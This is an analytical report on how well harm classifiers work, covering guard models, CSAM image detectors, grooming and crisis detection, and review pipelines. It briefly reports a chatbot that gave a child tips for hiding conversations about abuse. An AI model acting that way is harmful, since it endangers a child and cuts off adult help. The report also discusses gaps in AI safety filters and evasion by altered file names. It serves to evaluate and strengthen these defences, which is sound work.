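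The percentages depend on how finely each taxonomy divides its harms, and KORA alone supplies 26 of the 144 categories. The "output" group is broader than its name because it includes all of Perspective's categories, though Perspective was built to score comments by people. Egal and Taskin say that OpenAI's self-harm category is the only one in a working classifier that concerns the user's own safety, but the definition they list for Aegis also includes "expressions of self-harm intent". The main finding is better supported, because none of the coded definitions mentions a user who reports abuse by someone else.

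Classifiers sometimes flag content outside their definitions, so a missing category doesn't prove that a classifier would miss the message. Egal and Taskin tested six consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but no classifiers. They used five invented conversations based on research into how children disclose abuse, and scored each of the 30 final responses from 0, for ignoring the disclosure, to 3, for asking the kind of open question that trained interviewers use.

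No response scored 3. In one conversation, a child asking for help with science homework mentions being outside until one in the morning because "mums bf was in a mood again". Five chatbots offered brief sympathy and one ignored the remark. In another, a child asks whether being hit by someone who has been drinking "counts", then says to forget it. Three chatbots still treated the violence as important, and three dropped the subject.

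The chatbots did best when a child described a friend's father pulling her hair and asked how to keep their conversations secret. All six recognised the harm and recommended involving a trusted adult or a professional, although one also gave tips for hiding the conversations. The two raters initially disagreed about all six responses, so even this result is less certain than it looks. The whole test is small, but it somewhat supports the idea that chatbots respond better to explicit descriptions of abuse than to passing remarks.

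Adding a category for such disclosures would not be enough. Egal and Taskin note that children often complain about their parents, so false alarms would be common. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a real disclosure, a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate would raise about 25 false alarms for each real disclosure it found. Most filters also block flagged messages, which would silence a child who had just asked for help. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser.

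### Guard models on exploitation, self-harm and weapons

Guard models catch many explicit requests for harmful content. In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,761 harmful prompts from public benchmarks. It blocked 73.6% of them and wrongly blocked 4.8% of 600 harmless prompts, many of which were chosen because they looked harmful. Its precision, the share of blocked prompts that were harmful, was 99.3% in this test, where about nine in ten prompts were harmful. If only one prompt in 100 were harmful, its precision would be about 13%.

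For individual harms, they report F1 scores on a smaller set of 1,176 prompts. Recall must be at least F1 / (2 − F1), which is its value when precision is perfect. The table gives this minimum for the larger Llama Guard 3 model. Recall here means putting a prompt in the right category, so the share the model would block for any reason may be somewhat higher.

| Category | Prompts | F1, 8-billion model | F1, 1-billion model | Lowest possible recall, 8-billion model |
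|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | 200 | 0.775 | 0.610 | 63% |
| Sexual content, including child abuse | 300 | 0.734 | 0.762 | 58% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.616 | 52% |

The sexual category also includes adult material, so its score does not measure recall on child exploitation. If 100 of the 300 prompts were about child exploitation, a model could miss all of them, catch the other 200, raise 45 false alarms and still get the published F1 of 0.734. The real model almost certainly catches some of the child exploitation prompts.

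Results for self-harm also vary with the test. Llama Guard 4, a later version, did much worse on SalamahBench, an Arabic benchmark that scored responses instead of prompts. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for English prompts will hold for Arabic responses.

The shortage of examples is part of the difficulty. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had only about 1,300 prompts about self-harm in the data they used to train their own small models. They gave rare categories extra weight in training. When they removed this weighting from one small network, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196, and the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. False alarms also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, so a team that looked only at user complaints might have thought the model had improved.

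### A guard model as the judge of a benchmark

Researchers also use guard models to grade other AI systems, and a guard model with low recall makes those systems look safer than they are. For a 2024 trial version of the MLCommons benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues collected 560,170 responses from 13 chatbots and used the original Llama Guard to classify them. It flagged 27,045 (4.8%) as unsafe.

Three trained annotators then checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses. They judged 358 of the flagged responses and 88 of the unflagged ones unsafe. Applied to all the responses, these rates give a rough estimate of recall:

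caught = 27,045 × 358/660 ≈ 14,700

missed = 533,125 × 88/660 ≈ 71,100

recall = 14,700 / (14,700 + 71,100) ≈ 17%

The true figure could be quite different, because the sample was not random. Hate prompts produced 63% of all responses but only about a fifth of the flagged sample, and Vidgen and colleagues sampled the unflagged responses in a similar way. If unflagged responses about hate were rarely unsafe, there would be far fewer misses and recall would be higher. The sample was also too small for them to report results for each hazard.

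Vidgen and colleagues estimated Llama Guard's accuracy at 85.6% and judged that sufficient for the trial, but their published rates give about 85.1%. By the same rates, a grader that labelled every response safe would score 84.7%. The researchers warned against using the trial version to assess the safety of real systems, and planned to improve the grader.

### Weapons requests

General guard models usually have a weapons category, but published scores for it can be a poor guide to how well the models detect the most dangerous requests. Llama Guard 3's score of 0.775, for example, combines all kinds of weapons with ordinary violence. A question about a biological agent may read like microbiology coursework, without the obvious violent words of a request for help with an assault, but answering it could do far more harm if the person asking is capable and malicious.

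The prompts in a public benchmark may also be too simple. Vidgen and colleagues left specialist terms out of their prompts so that they could publish them safely, and they acknowledge that this made the prompts a less effective test. A guard model could do well on plainly worded requests and still fail to recognise the technical language an expert would use.

A dedicated weapons classifier can use a much more precise definition of the harm and learn from specialist examples. To find out whether this makes it better than a general guard model, a developer would have to run both on the same requests. Biosecurity or chemistry experts would need to write and label these requests in a secure setting. The test should also include legitimate questions from students, doctors and researchers. The developer could then set both classifiers to block the same share of legitimate questions, perhaps 1%,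 and compare their recall on the dangerous ones. Otherwise, the dedicated classifier might appear better only because it blocks more requests of every kind.

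## Detectors built for one harm

OpenAI's Moderation API is a general classifier that developers can use to check text and images for harmful content. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers, warns that the API "isn’t a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection". The API's category for sexual content involving people under 18 covers only text.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a specialised detector for CSAM in images. The company estimates that the detector flags 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). But in a separate test, the detector caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with at least 84.5% for every other racial group reported.

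### From a definition to a trained detector

To build a specialised detector, a developer first needs a definition that experts can apply to one item at a time. A definition of CSAM has to specify whether it covers images of people whose age is unclear, drawings, AI-generated pictures and family photos that contain nudity. The developer then needs examples that trained analysts have checked against the definition. For CSAM, these have to come from a partner that can lawfully hold them, such as NCMEC or a police force.

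The developer also needs look-alike negatives, which are legal items that resemble the harm, such as adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. If all the harmless training pictures show landscapes and cars, the detector can do well just by recognising nudity, which makes it only an adult-content filter.

Test results also look better when the harmless examples are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 0.1% of everyday pictures and 20% of adult pornography. On a site where 5% of legal uploads are pornographic and the rest are everyday pictures, it would wrongly flag about 1.1% of legal uploads, 11 times the rate in a test on everyday pictures alone.

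Before testing, the developer has to remove duplicates and near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets. Suppose 30% of the test images are altered copies of training images, and the detector catches 99% of those but only 75% of the others. Measured recall is then 82%, but the figure that matters is 75%, because hash matching can already find most altered copies of known images and the operator needs the detector for new ones.

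In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise CSAM from file and folder names alone, so nobody had to store an image. Project VIC International, a non-profit that works on tools against CSAM, supplied 1.01 million labelled file paths from 55,312 storage systems. Files on one drive often share folder names, so a model could score well just by matching folder names from its training data. To prevent this, the researchers put all the files from each storage system in either the training set or the test set.

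Their best model had a recall of 0.94, but this is an average over three kinds of material.

| Label | File paths |
|---|---|
| CSAM | 33,901 |
| Exploitative images of children, or age hard to judge | 250,724 |
| Computer-generated or animated exploitation of children | 7,927 |
| All three, treated as harmful | 292,552 |

A recall of 0.94 on 292,552 files means about 17,600 misses. If all of them were in the CSAM row, recall on CSAM would be 48%. The misses are probably spread more evenly, but only separate results for each row could show that. A detector for one harm therefore needs results by subcategory, just as a general classifier does.

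Pereira and colleagues also tested the model on harmless file paths from other sources and on harmful paths they had altered to imitate attempts to avoid detection. Recall stayed high on the altered paths. The researchers report the false positive rate on harmless paths as 0.5% in one place and about 1% in another. If one file in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 54 would be correct at the lower rate and one in 107 at the higher, so reviewers would have to check about twice as many files to find each harmful one.

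### How OpenAI built and tested its classifier

OpenAI trained and evaluated its image classifier on access-controlled data from NCMEC's past cases, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI says developers have to send images to the classifier in a separate request, because its tool for moderating a chatbot's replies as the chatbot writes them does not support the classifier.

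Besides its main CSAM score, the classifier has a signal for whether the material may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available classifier has. OpenAI's model card (2026), which describes the classifier and its tests, also covers extra signals for severe subcategories and the removal of duplicates. OpenAI calls the extra signals "internal", so outside users may not receive them.

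The card separates offline evaluation, on a fixed set of labelled images, from online evaluation, on images that people upload. Offline evaluation can measure recall because the abusive images are already labelled. But OpenAI's training data also came from NCMEC, so a good offline result mainly shows that the classifier recognises the kinds of material that reach NCMEC, and unreported material may look different.

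Offline precision is a poor guide to precision in use, which depends on how common abuse is on the platform. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, says the card explains that the two can differ greatly.

Citing the card, ROOST also reports that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, who are the least able to report abuse themselves, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A platform that hosts mostly video would need another tool or its own test with an authorised partner.

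### What 48% fewer flags means

The online comparison covered user-uploaded images. For every 10,000 images the earlier tool flagged, the new classifier would flag about 5,200 and find roughly the same number of abuse images. Each of its flags would be 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52), which matches OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

These figures also imply that at most about 52% of the earlier tool's flags were correct. The new classifier made 5,200 flags, so it found at most 5,200 abuse images, and the earlier tool found about as many in 10,000 flags. The new classifier's precision could still be anywhere from very low to nearly 100%. For example, if 5% of the earlier tool's flags were correct, about 10% of the new classifier's were.

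The comparison does not give recall either. Each tool might have found 500 of 550 abuse images, or 500 of 5,000. OpenAI could learn more by checking whether the tools found the same ones. If each found 500 but only 400 of those were the same, there must have been at least 600 abuse images, and neither tool's recall could be above 83%.

Even that would leave out images that neither tool flagged. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that the company's experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. This protects users' privacy and spares reviewers, but if OpenAI followed the same rule in its online comparison, nobody checked the remaining images for abuse.

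The result also depends on the threshold OpenAI chose, which reduced the number of flags while finding about the same amount of abuse. A lower threshold might have found more abuse with the same number of flags as before. A platform whose reviewers can't keep up will prefer fewer flags, while one with spare reviewers may want to find more abuse.

Newsroom America does not identify the "existing tool" in the comparison. In September 2025 OpenAI was using a classifier from Thorn to check uploads for new CSAM, so the earlier tool may have been partly or wholly Thorn's. OpenAI did not compare its classifier with an adult-content filter, so the 48% can't show how much better a specialised detector is than an NSFW score.

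OpenAI or NCMEC could compare a detector built for child sexual abuse images with a general NSFW classifier by running both on the same verified abuse images and legal look-alikes, setting each to flag an equal share of the legal images, and comparing recall. The difference would probably be largest for abuse images without nudity, which an NSFW classifier is not designed to find.

### The gap in recall between racial groups

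The model card reports recall by estimated age, race and sex. Recall was about 61.3% on abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The classifier therefore missed abuse images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often as those tagged as other groups.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Even if only 100 test images had the tag, the true recall for such images would probably be between about 51% and 70%. Tagging mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, because random mistakes would make the groups more alike and the reported gap smaller than the true one.

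An overall recall figure could have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the abuse images were tagged as Black and recall on the others averaged 88%, overall recall would still be 85.3%.

The cause is still unclear. The training data may contain too few images of Black children, or the images tagged as Black may differ in quality, age or source. OpenAI could test the second possibility by comparing images that are similar in those respects. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so a test by skin tone might show more precisely where the classifier fails.

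An operator can't easily correct the gap by changing the threshold. Lowering it for every image would catch more abuse of Black children but also cause more false alarms for all groups. Lowering it for only one group would require software to guess the race of the people in each image, which adds another source of error. If a lack of data turns out to be the cause, more representative training data is a better remedy.

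Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the figure and say other developers should be expected to look for the same problem. They note that greater transparency has reduced racial bias elsewhere in image recognition. Two of them, Camille François and Juliet Shen, are connected with ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, so the paper's praise is not entirely independent. It still criticizes the racial gap directly.

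### Three partners and three measures

Before the release, OpenAI let some other companies try the classifier. Newsroom America reports one result from each of three partners.

| Partner | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Precision for new CSAM, at a high threshold |
| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to action |
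| SafetyKit, a moderation company | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall on one subcategory |

The three figures measure different things, so they don't show that the classifier worked best for SafetyKit and worst for invideo AI. The same classifier could produce all three at the same threshold.

The 72% is encouraging for a harm this rare, but it covers only the flags with the highest scores and does not measure recall. If fal's reviewers confirmed 72 of 100 such flags while another 500 abuse images scored lower, those flags would have caught only 13% of the abuse images. Some of the other 28% of flags may have been known CSAM rather than mistakes.

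Precision at fal is also unlikely to carry over to other services. People may misuse an image generator to make CSAM much more often than they upload it to a furniture marketplace, for example. If abuse were ten times rarer elsewhere and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 72% to about 20%.

The ban rate at invideo AI depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. Reviewers might confirm abuse in several images from the same account, which leads to only one ban, or they might ban an account for something less serious than CSAM.

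Of the three figures, only SafetyKit's 90% measures recall. It is particularly useful because tools that combine nudity detection with age estimation from photographed faces are weak on drawings. To judge the figure, a buyer would need to know how many cases SafetyKit used and where they came from. The buyer would also need to know how many legal drawings the classifier flagged, because a detector that flags every cartoon would catch every illegal one.

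### Classifiers from Thorn, Google and Discord

OpenAI entered this market late. François and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there were fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM. Platforms that disclosed which outside classifier they used nearly always named Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API.

| Supplier | What it checks | What users receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images | A CSAM score and a signal for AI-generated material |
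| Thorn | Images, video and text | A risk score, with hash matching in some versions |
| Google | Images and video | A priority for human review |

Google's tool gives each item a review priority, which is higher when the item is more likely to be CSAM. But a platform that reviews only the highest-priority items still has to find out how much CSAM is in the rest.

Thorn released its classifier for new child sexual abuse material in November 2024 together with Hive, which sells moderation models. Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse images* (2024) reports that Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, described extensive testing to reduce errors but would not share any figures. Guo said platforms would not want a tool that was wrong in 99 out of 100 flags, but that sets a very low bar for precision and does not address recall.

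Some platforms build their own detectors. Discord, a chat service, started with an open-source model that recognises what pictures show and measures how similar they are. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the model gave promising results on new CSAM. People review each match, and Discord reports confirmed ones to NCMEC and adds them to the PhotoDNA database. Other platforms can then find those images by hash matching, even if they have no classifier of their own.

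Discord's approach can find new images that resemble abuse that people have already seen, but a very different image may not match anything. In describing this work, Discord reports only "promising results" on accuracy, so other platforms can't tell how many such images it misses.

### Model cards for child safety tools

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. They have since become common for AI models in general. In April 2026 François and colleagues, including Mitchell, argued that child safety tools urgently needed model cards. They wrote that organisations routinely give up on such tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to use them, and that a lack of technical transparency had halted several child safety programmes in the European Union.

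François and colleagues describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which the first company to publish an imperfect result has nothing to compare it with, while its competitors can stay silent. This could happen to OpenAI. Its card reports that its classifier misses 39% of abuse images tagged as Black, but buyers have no such figure for Thorn or Google, whose classifiers might do better or worse. Choosing either supplier because it has no published weakness would reward it for not publishing.

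ROOST is trying to make missing information more visible. Coop, its free software for reviewing flagged content, shows a model card for every outside tool it connects to, with empty fields where the supplier has provided nothing. ROOST has also begun a study of how accurate CSAM detection tools are. The study is led by Rebecca Portnoff, who was Thorn's vice-president of data science in 2024.

A model card is still a supplier's account of its own product. In its card, OpenAI calls for independent benchmarks that test several tools on the same material, and a closed evaluation server could provide one. Until one exists, a buyer can use the card to decide what to test. For example, it could ask an authorised partner for results on young children or on the kinds of image the buyer's users upload.

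### Sentinel and the search for grooming

Detecting grooming needs a different design because the harm is spread over many messages, each of which may look harmless. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, built a detector called Sentinel for this problem and released its code in August 2025.

Sentinel turns chat messages into embeddings and compares them with two collections of examples. One contains messages from conversations that broke Roblox's rules on endangering children, and the other contains ordinary chat. A message scores high if it is closer to the harmful examples than to the ordinary ones. Sentinel then analyzes how the scores are distributed across a user's recent messages, including whether a few are far higher than the rest (skewness).

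In an invented example, an adult sends 195 harmless messages that score 0 and five suspicious ones that score 0.9, for an average of 0.0225. A teenager who jokes a lot sends 200 messages that all score 0.03. Ranking users by average score would put the teenager first, but a measure of skewness would pick out the adult, whose scores are much more skewed.

This design does not need a huge training set, since developers can add new examples to the collections without training a new model. But it depends on which cases Roblox already knows about. If moderators have mostly confirmed cases in which an adult asked for pictures, Sentinel has few examples to compare with messages from an adult who slowly gains a child's trust and then moves the conversation to another app.

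Roblox said that Sentinel helped it send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to NCMEC in the first half of 2025. Such reports could help someone act, perhaps before a child was harmed. But the count doesn't establish Sentinel's recall, because 1,200 cases would be most of the grooming on the platform if the total were 1,500 and very little of it if the total were 50,000. Roblox could estimate recall by checking how often Sentinel had already flagged the cases that children, parents or police later reported, though this would leave out children who never told anyone.

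### Crisis detection with clinicians

People in a suicidal crisis often write nothing that breaks a rule, so a detector needs a definition of the writer's condition. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians on how ChatGPT should recognise and respond to signs of distress, and published the results in October 2025. The work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

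OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is over a million people.

Low prevalence reduces precision here, as elsewhere. Of 100,000 users, 150 would be in this group. A detector with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would find 135 of the 150 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a more careful reply and a helpline number, but it would be much harder to justify if every flag led to a call to the police.

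The 0.15% figure also depends on how accurate the detection was. If it missed half of the people in crisis, the true share would be about twice as high. The figure counts only "explicit" signs, so it may leave out somebody who calmly says goodbye to friends or asks who will look after a pet but never mentions suicide.

Clinicians know enough to write a better definition, but they do not always agree. When they graded ChatGPT's answers in these conversations, any two of them agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These figures do not measure detection errors, because the clinicians were judging replies rather than whether a user was in danger. But the figures suggest that reference labels for a crisis detector should come from several clinicians, with their disagreements recorded.

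### Classifiers that read a policy

An operator may not need to train a detector for each harm, because a policy-reading model can take a written definition and decide whether it applies to a piece of content. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a text model that OpenAI released for others to download and run. It is based on an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

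OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. The aim was for it to reason from a policy to a decision, so that it could apply policies it had not seen before. OpenAI can therefore change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches new products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

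An operator could write that a message counts as a threat if it implies harm and suggests the sender knows where someone will be, even if the wording is polite. This definition would cover "I know when your shift ends." A toxicity classifier would need new training data to learn the same rule.

How an operator writes the policy strongly affects recall, as Zhu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found when they split definitions into separate checks. With such checks, GPT-5.4 reached 90.8% recall in Zhu and colleagues' test without any training on that harm, a higher rate than many trained detectors achieve.

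When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content by reading a written policy, it acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still perform better. Policy-reading models also cost more to run. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power.

Operators can reduce the cost by using a cheap classifier to select which items go to the policy-reading model, but the system's recall then can't exceed the cheap classifier's. If a toxicity classifier forwards 60% of real threats and the policy-reading model detects 95% of those, the system catches 57%. A better policy can't recover the 40% that were never forwarded. The cheap classifier should therefore have very high recall on the specific harm, even if most of what it forwards is harmless.

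An operator who gives a model a written policy still needs verified examples to test whether the model applies it correctly. For threats or suicidal messages, experts can write or collect a few hundred cases. For CSAM, only an authorised body can run the test, and gpt-oss-safeguard can't classify images because it accepts only text. Policy-reading models are therefore most useful for harms in text that experts can define clearly and that no good specialised detector covers.

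### Ageing, inherited gaps and few suppliers

Specialised detectors can go out of date. People who want to avoid detection change their wording and file names, and new image generators produce pictures unlike any in the training data. A test set made from past cases will not reveal this problem, because it doesn't include these changes. General classifiers go out of date too, but a specialised detector may lose more accuracy when the few signs it relies on disappear.

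Testers can check for this in advance by altering file paths, as Pereira and colleagues did, though they can only try the changes they think of. Discord adds confirmed new images to a shared list, which helps detectors find copies of them. To keep finding new kinds of material, a developer has to retrain the detector regularly and test it on cases that experts confirmed after training ended.

Gaps in training data can also cause a detector to miss abuse. OpenAI depends on examples from NCMEC, and Thorn trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's CyberTipline, which receives reports from platforms. If those platforms rarely detect abuse of a particular group of children, few images of it will reach NCMEC, and later detectors trained on NCMEC's data may miss it too. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image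 Database, to perform differently.

Two detectors trained on data from the same source may miss the same images, so a platform that buys both may gain less than it expects. A second detector trained on a different national collection, or people reviewing user reports, would be a better check.

Dependence on a few suppliers is harder for a platform to solve. OpenAI's classifier adds a free option, but according to ROOST, an organisation must apply and show that it can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. This condition is reasonable for such sensitive material, but small companies without trained reviewers may be unable to meet it, even though Coop offers free software for reviewing and reporting content.

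If most platforms use the same classifier, an image it misses on one will probably get past the others too. A supplier can also change or withdraw a service that many platforms depend on, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. Any platform that relies on an outside detector should record which version it uses and keep the results of its own reviews. It can then notice if confirmed cases drop after an update, and compare its past results with those of a replacement.

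## Setting thresholds and dividing work between machines and experts

Even a good specialised detector raises many false alarms when the harm is very rare, so operators combine it with other tools and people. A system for abuse images might compare every upload with a list of known files, then use a general filter at a low threshold to narrow the pool. A specialised detector would then check the remaining images and send the ones it flags to experts.

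The detector and the experts see only what the previous stage forwards. Let r₁ be the share of harmful items that the general filter forwards, r₂ the share of those that the detector flags, and r₃ the share of those that the experts recognise. Then:

recall of the whole system = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

None of these rates can exceed 100%, so the system's recall can't be higher than r₁. An operator should therefore test the filter on verified examples of the severe harm and lower its threshold until it flags nearly all of them. A vendor's default threshold may suit the broad category but be far too high for the specific harm.

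### The workload at each stage

Suppose a platform receives 10 million items, 100 of them harmful, and a general filter catches 95% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The filter would flag 95 harmful items and about 100,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be just under 0.1%. At ten seconds an item, reviewers would spend about 278 hours checking the flagged items to find those 95.

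The operator then adds a specialised detector, which flags 90% of the harmful items it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers get about 86 harmful items and 2,000 false alarms, and can read them all in under six hours. Precision rises to about 4%, but the detector misses nine or ten harmful items that the filter had caught.

The table compares this design with two others. The detector has a lower false alarm rate in the other two because it receives more ordinary items, which are easier to tell apart from the harm.

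| Design | Items the detector scores | Harmful items found, on average | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General filter alone | None | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Filter, then detector | 100,000 | 85.5 | 2,000 | 4.1% |
| Filter at a lower threshold (99% recall, 5% false alarms), then detector | 500,000 | 89.1 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Detector on every item | 10 million | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

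Lowering the filter's threshold catches 3.6 more harmful items but adds 3,000 false alarms, about 830 for each extra item caught. Removing the filter catches only another 0.9 items and adds another 5,000 false alarms, about 5,600 for each extra item. An operator can use these figures, which each design's average precision doesn't show, to decide how far to loosen the filter.

The last row also shows that the general filter doesn't improve detection in this system and only reduces the number of items the detector must score. If the operator can run the detector on every item, it may not need the filter. A better detector can also reduce the reviewers' work without missing more harmful items, as OpenAI's did when it flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool.

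### Routes that bypass the filter

Hash matching should run on every item, including those the general filter would pass. If 40 of the 100 harmful items are copies that hash matching finds, and the filter and detector find 85.5% of the other 60, the three together find about 91.

People also need a way to report harm that no machine has flagged, since a victim can report an image that no classifier would recognise. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the public sent only about 170,000 of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025, and more than 5,700 came directly from victims. NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service that creates hashes of explicit images taken before a person turned 18, so that participating platforms can look for copies. It received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos.

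Random checks can reveal a serious failure of the filter. In the example, the operator could run the specialised detector on a random 1% of the 9.9 million items that the filter passed. If the filter had missed 5,000 harmful items instead of five, this sample would contain about 50 of them, and the detector would flag about 45 of them. Reviewers would also have to read roughly 80 false alarms.

If the filter had missed only five items, there would be a 95% chance that the sample contained none of them. Finding no misses in the sample is therefore good evidence that the filter hasn't failed badly, but it barely helps distinguish 95% recall from 85%. Experts should also read some items that neither tool flagged, because the detector may miss the same kinds of content as the filter.

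### Combining detectors

An operator with several detectors can flag an item if any of them flags it, if a majority do, or only if all do. Suppose the same platform has three detectors, each with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False alarms among 10 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags the item | 99.2% | 297,000 |
| At least two of the three flag it | 89.6% | 3,000 |
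| All three flag it | 51.2% | 10 |

For the first row, the chance that all three miss a harmful item is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. For the last row, the chance that all three catch it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. These calculations assume that the detectors make mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, every row would show 80% recall and 100,000 false alarms. Real detectors usually fall between these extremes, so an operator has to measure the combination instead of multiplying the vendors' figures.

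The "any" rule suits a first stage because later stages can't correct its misses. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used it to build a public dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs for training image generators. They first removed 1.29 million LAION images missing from LAION's own cleaned release. They then deleted every image flagged by any of three NSFW detectors, two public (Falcon and Bumble) and one internal. This removed another 1.19 million images, about 1% of the pool.

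Finally, they took a small set of NSFW images and looked by hand at their 100 nearest neighbours, the remaining images with the most similar embeddings. They found nothing harmful. The embeddings came from DINOv2, a general image model rather than an NSFW detector. If all three detectors had missed a large group of images like the starting ones, this check would probably have found some of them.

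The check can't show how much unsafe material remains, because the researchers chose images for their similarity to a starting set rather than at random. The dataset could contain thousands of unsafe pictures of a kind absent from that set without changing the result. The starting images may also have been obvious cases, which the detectors were most likely to catch.

A random sample would have allowed an estimate of how many unsafe images the filters missed. If 3,000 images drawn at random from the 118.6 million left had contained nothing unsafe, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 119,000 missed images. If half of the 1.19 million deleted images were truly unsafe, the filters' recall would then be at least 83%. However, neither check would help much with a severe harm that appeared in only 100 images in the whole pool.

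Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that their safety filters don't have perfect recall, and advise anyone who deploys a model trained on the data to check its outputs as well. They also found that many rejected images were only mildly unsafe or were safe. Bumble's borderline rejections included nudes in paintings and sculptures, and Falcon rejected many images that weren't clearly unsafe.

A detector can delete a lot of harmless art through false alarms like these and still miss most of what its user wants to remove. Falcon is probably the FalconsAI model that caught only 40.7% of the unsafe images in the KidsNanny team's test.

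### What experts add

Experts can use information that is not in the item. For a threat, they can check whether the sender knows the target, what the two said earlier and whether the sender has made threats before. "I know when your shift ends" may come from a parent offering a lift or from a former partner under a restraining order.

The Stanford study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) describes similar judgements about child abuse reports, drawing on interviews with 66 people, including police officers, platform employees and NCMEC staff. An adult of 22 may look 17, and an analyst may know that the person in a decades-old image is safe and already identified. Whether a picture is illegal under US law depends partly on how it presents a child, so moderators need guidance to tell an innocent family photo from an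 illegal one. The words sent with an image can also change its meaning. One investigator contrasted posting a shocking image as a taunt about a sports team with posting it as a threat to a child.

Experts often disagree. Any two of the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies differed about a quarter of the time. Amazon's figures give a rough indication for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In 2025, hotlines such as NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation sent Amazon 676 notices of possible CSAM, and Amazon judged that 595 (88%) concerned CSAM. The other 81 weren't necessarily disagreements, because the hotlines had called the material only "possible" CSAM.

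Overall agreement between analysts can be misleading when the harm is rare. Suppose two analysts each read the same 1,000 items and mark 20 as harmful, with 12 in common. They agree on 984 of the 1,000 items, or 98.4%. But of the 28 items that at least one analyst marked as harmful, they agree on only 12, or 43%. An operator should ask for the second figure, because almost all the agreement in the first comes from items that anyone would call harmless.

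Some disagreements about how to classify a file can't be settled definitively. Grossman and colleagues report that one platform classed a widely shared meme as CSAM, but NCMEC did not. The platform kept reporting the meme after NCMEC told it about the disagreement, and police officers spent a great deal of time closing the reports. An employee at one platform pointed out that different juries might reach different conclusions about the same file, and that nobody can assure a company in advance that a file is legal.

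Experts also struggle when an item contains too little information. Police told the researchers that two reports, each about one person uploading one image, can look nearly identical, yet one may lead nowhere while the other may uncover ongoing abuse. In one case, a report about a single upload led to five arrests.

### Verification and the strain on reviewers

NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that companies use. By the end of 2025, NCMEC had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A wrong entry could therefore cause false alarms on dozens of services.

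Repeated review works like the rule that all detectors must agree. If each review wrongly confirms one legal image in 100, and the mistakes are independent, all three reviews will confirm only one legal image in a million. The mistakes probably aren't independent for hard cases, such as an adult who looks very young. If each review also recognises 95% of the illegal images, all three will confirm about 86%. Missing the other 14% is acceptable for a shared list, which is only one of several defences. Requiring three confirmations would be a poor rule for an urgent case, where one analyst's concern should be enough to alert the police.

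According to Grossman and colleagues, platforms can reduce the psychological harm to reviewers by offering counselling, rotating staff between tasks and showing images in black and white. They can also let the moderator who finds an image delete it directly, so that no second employee has to see it.

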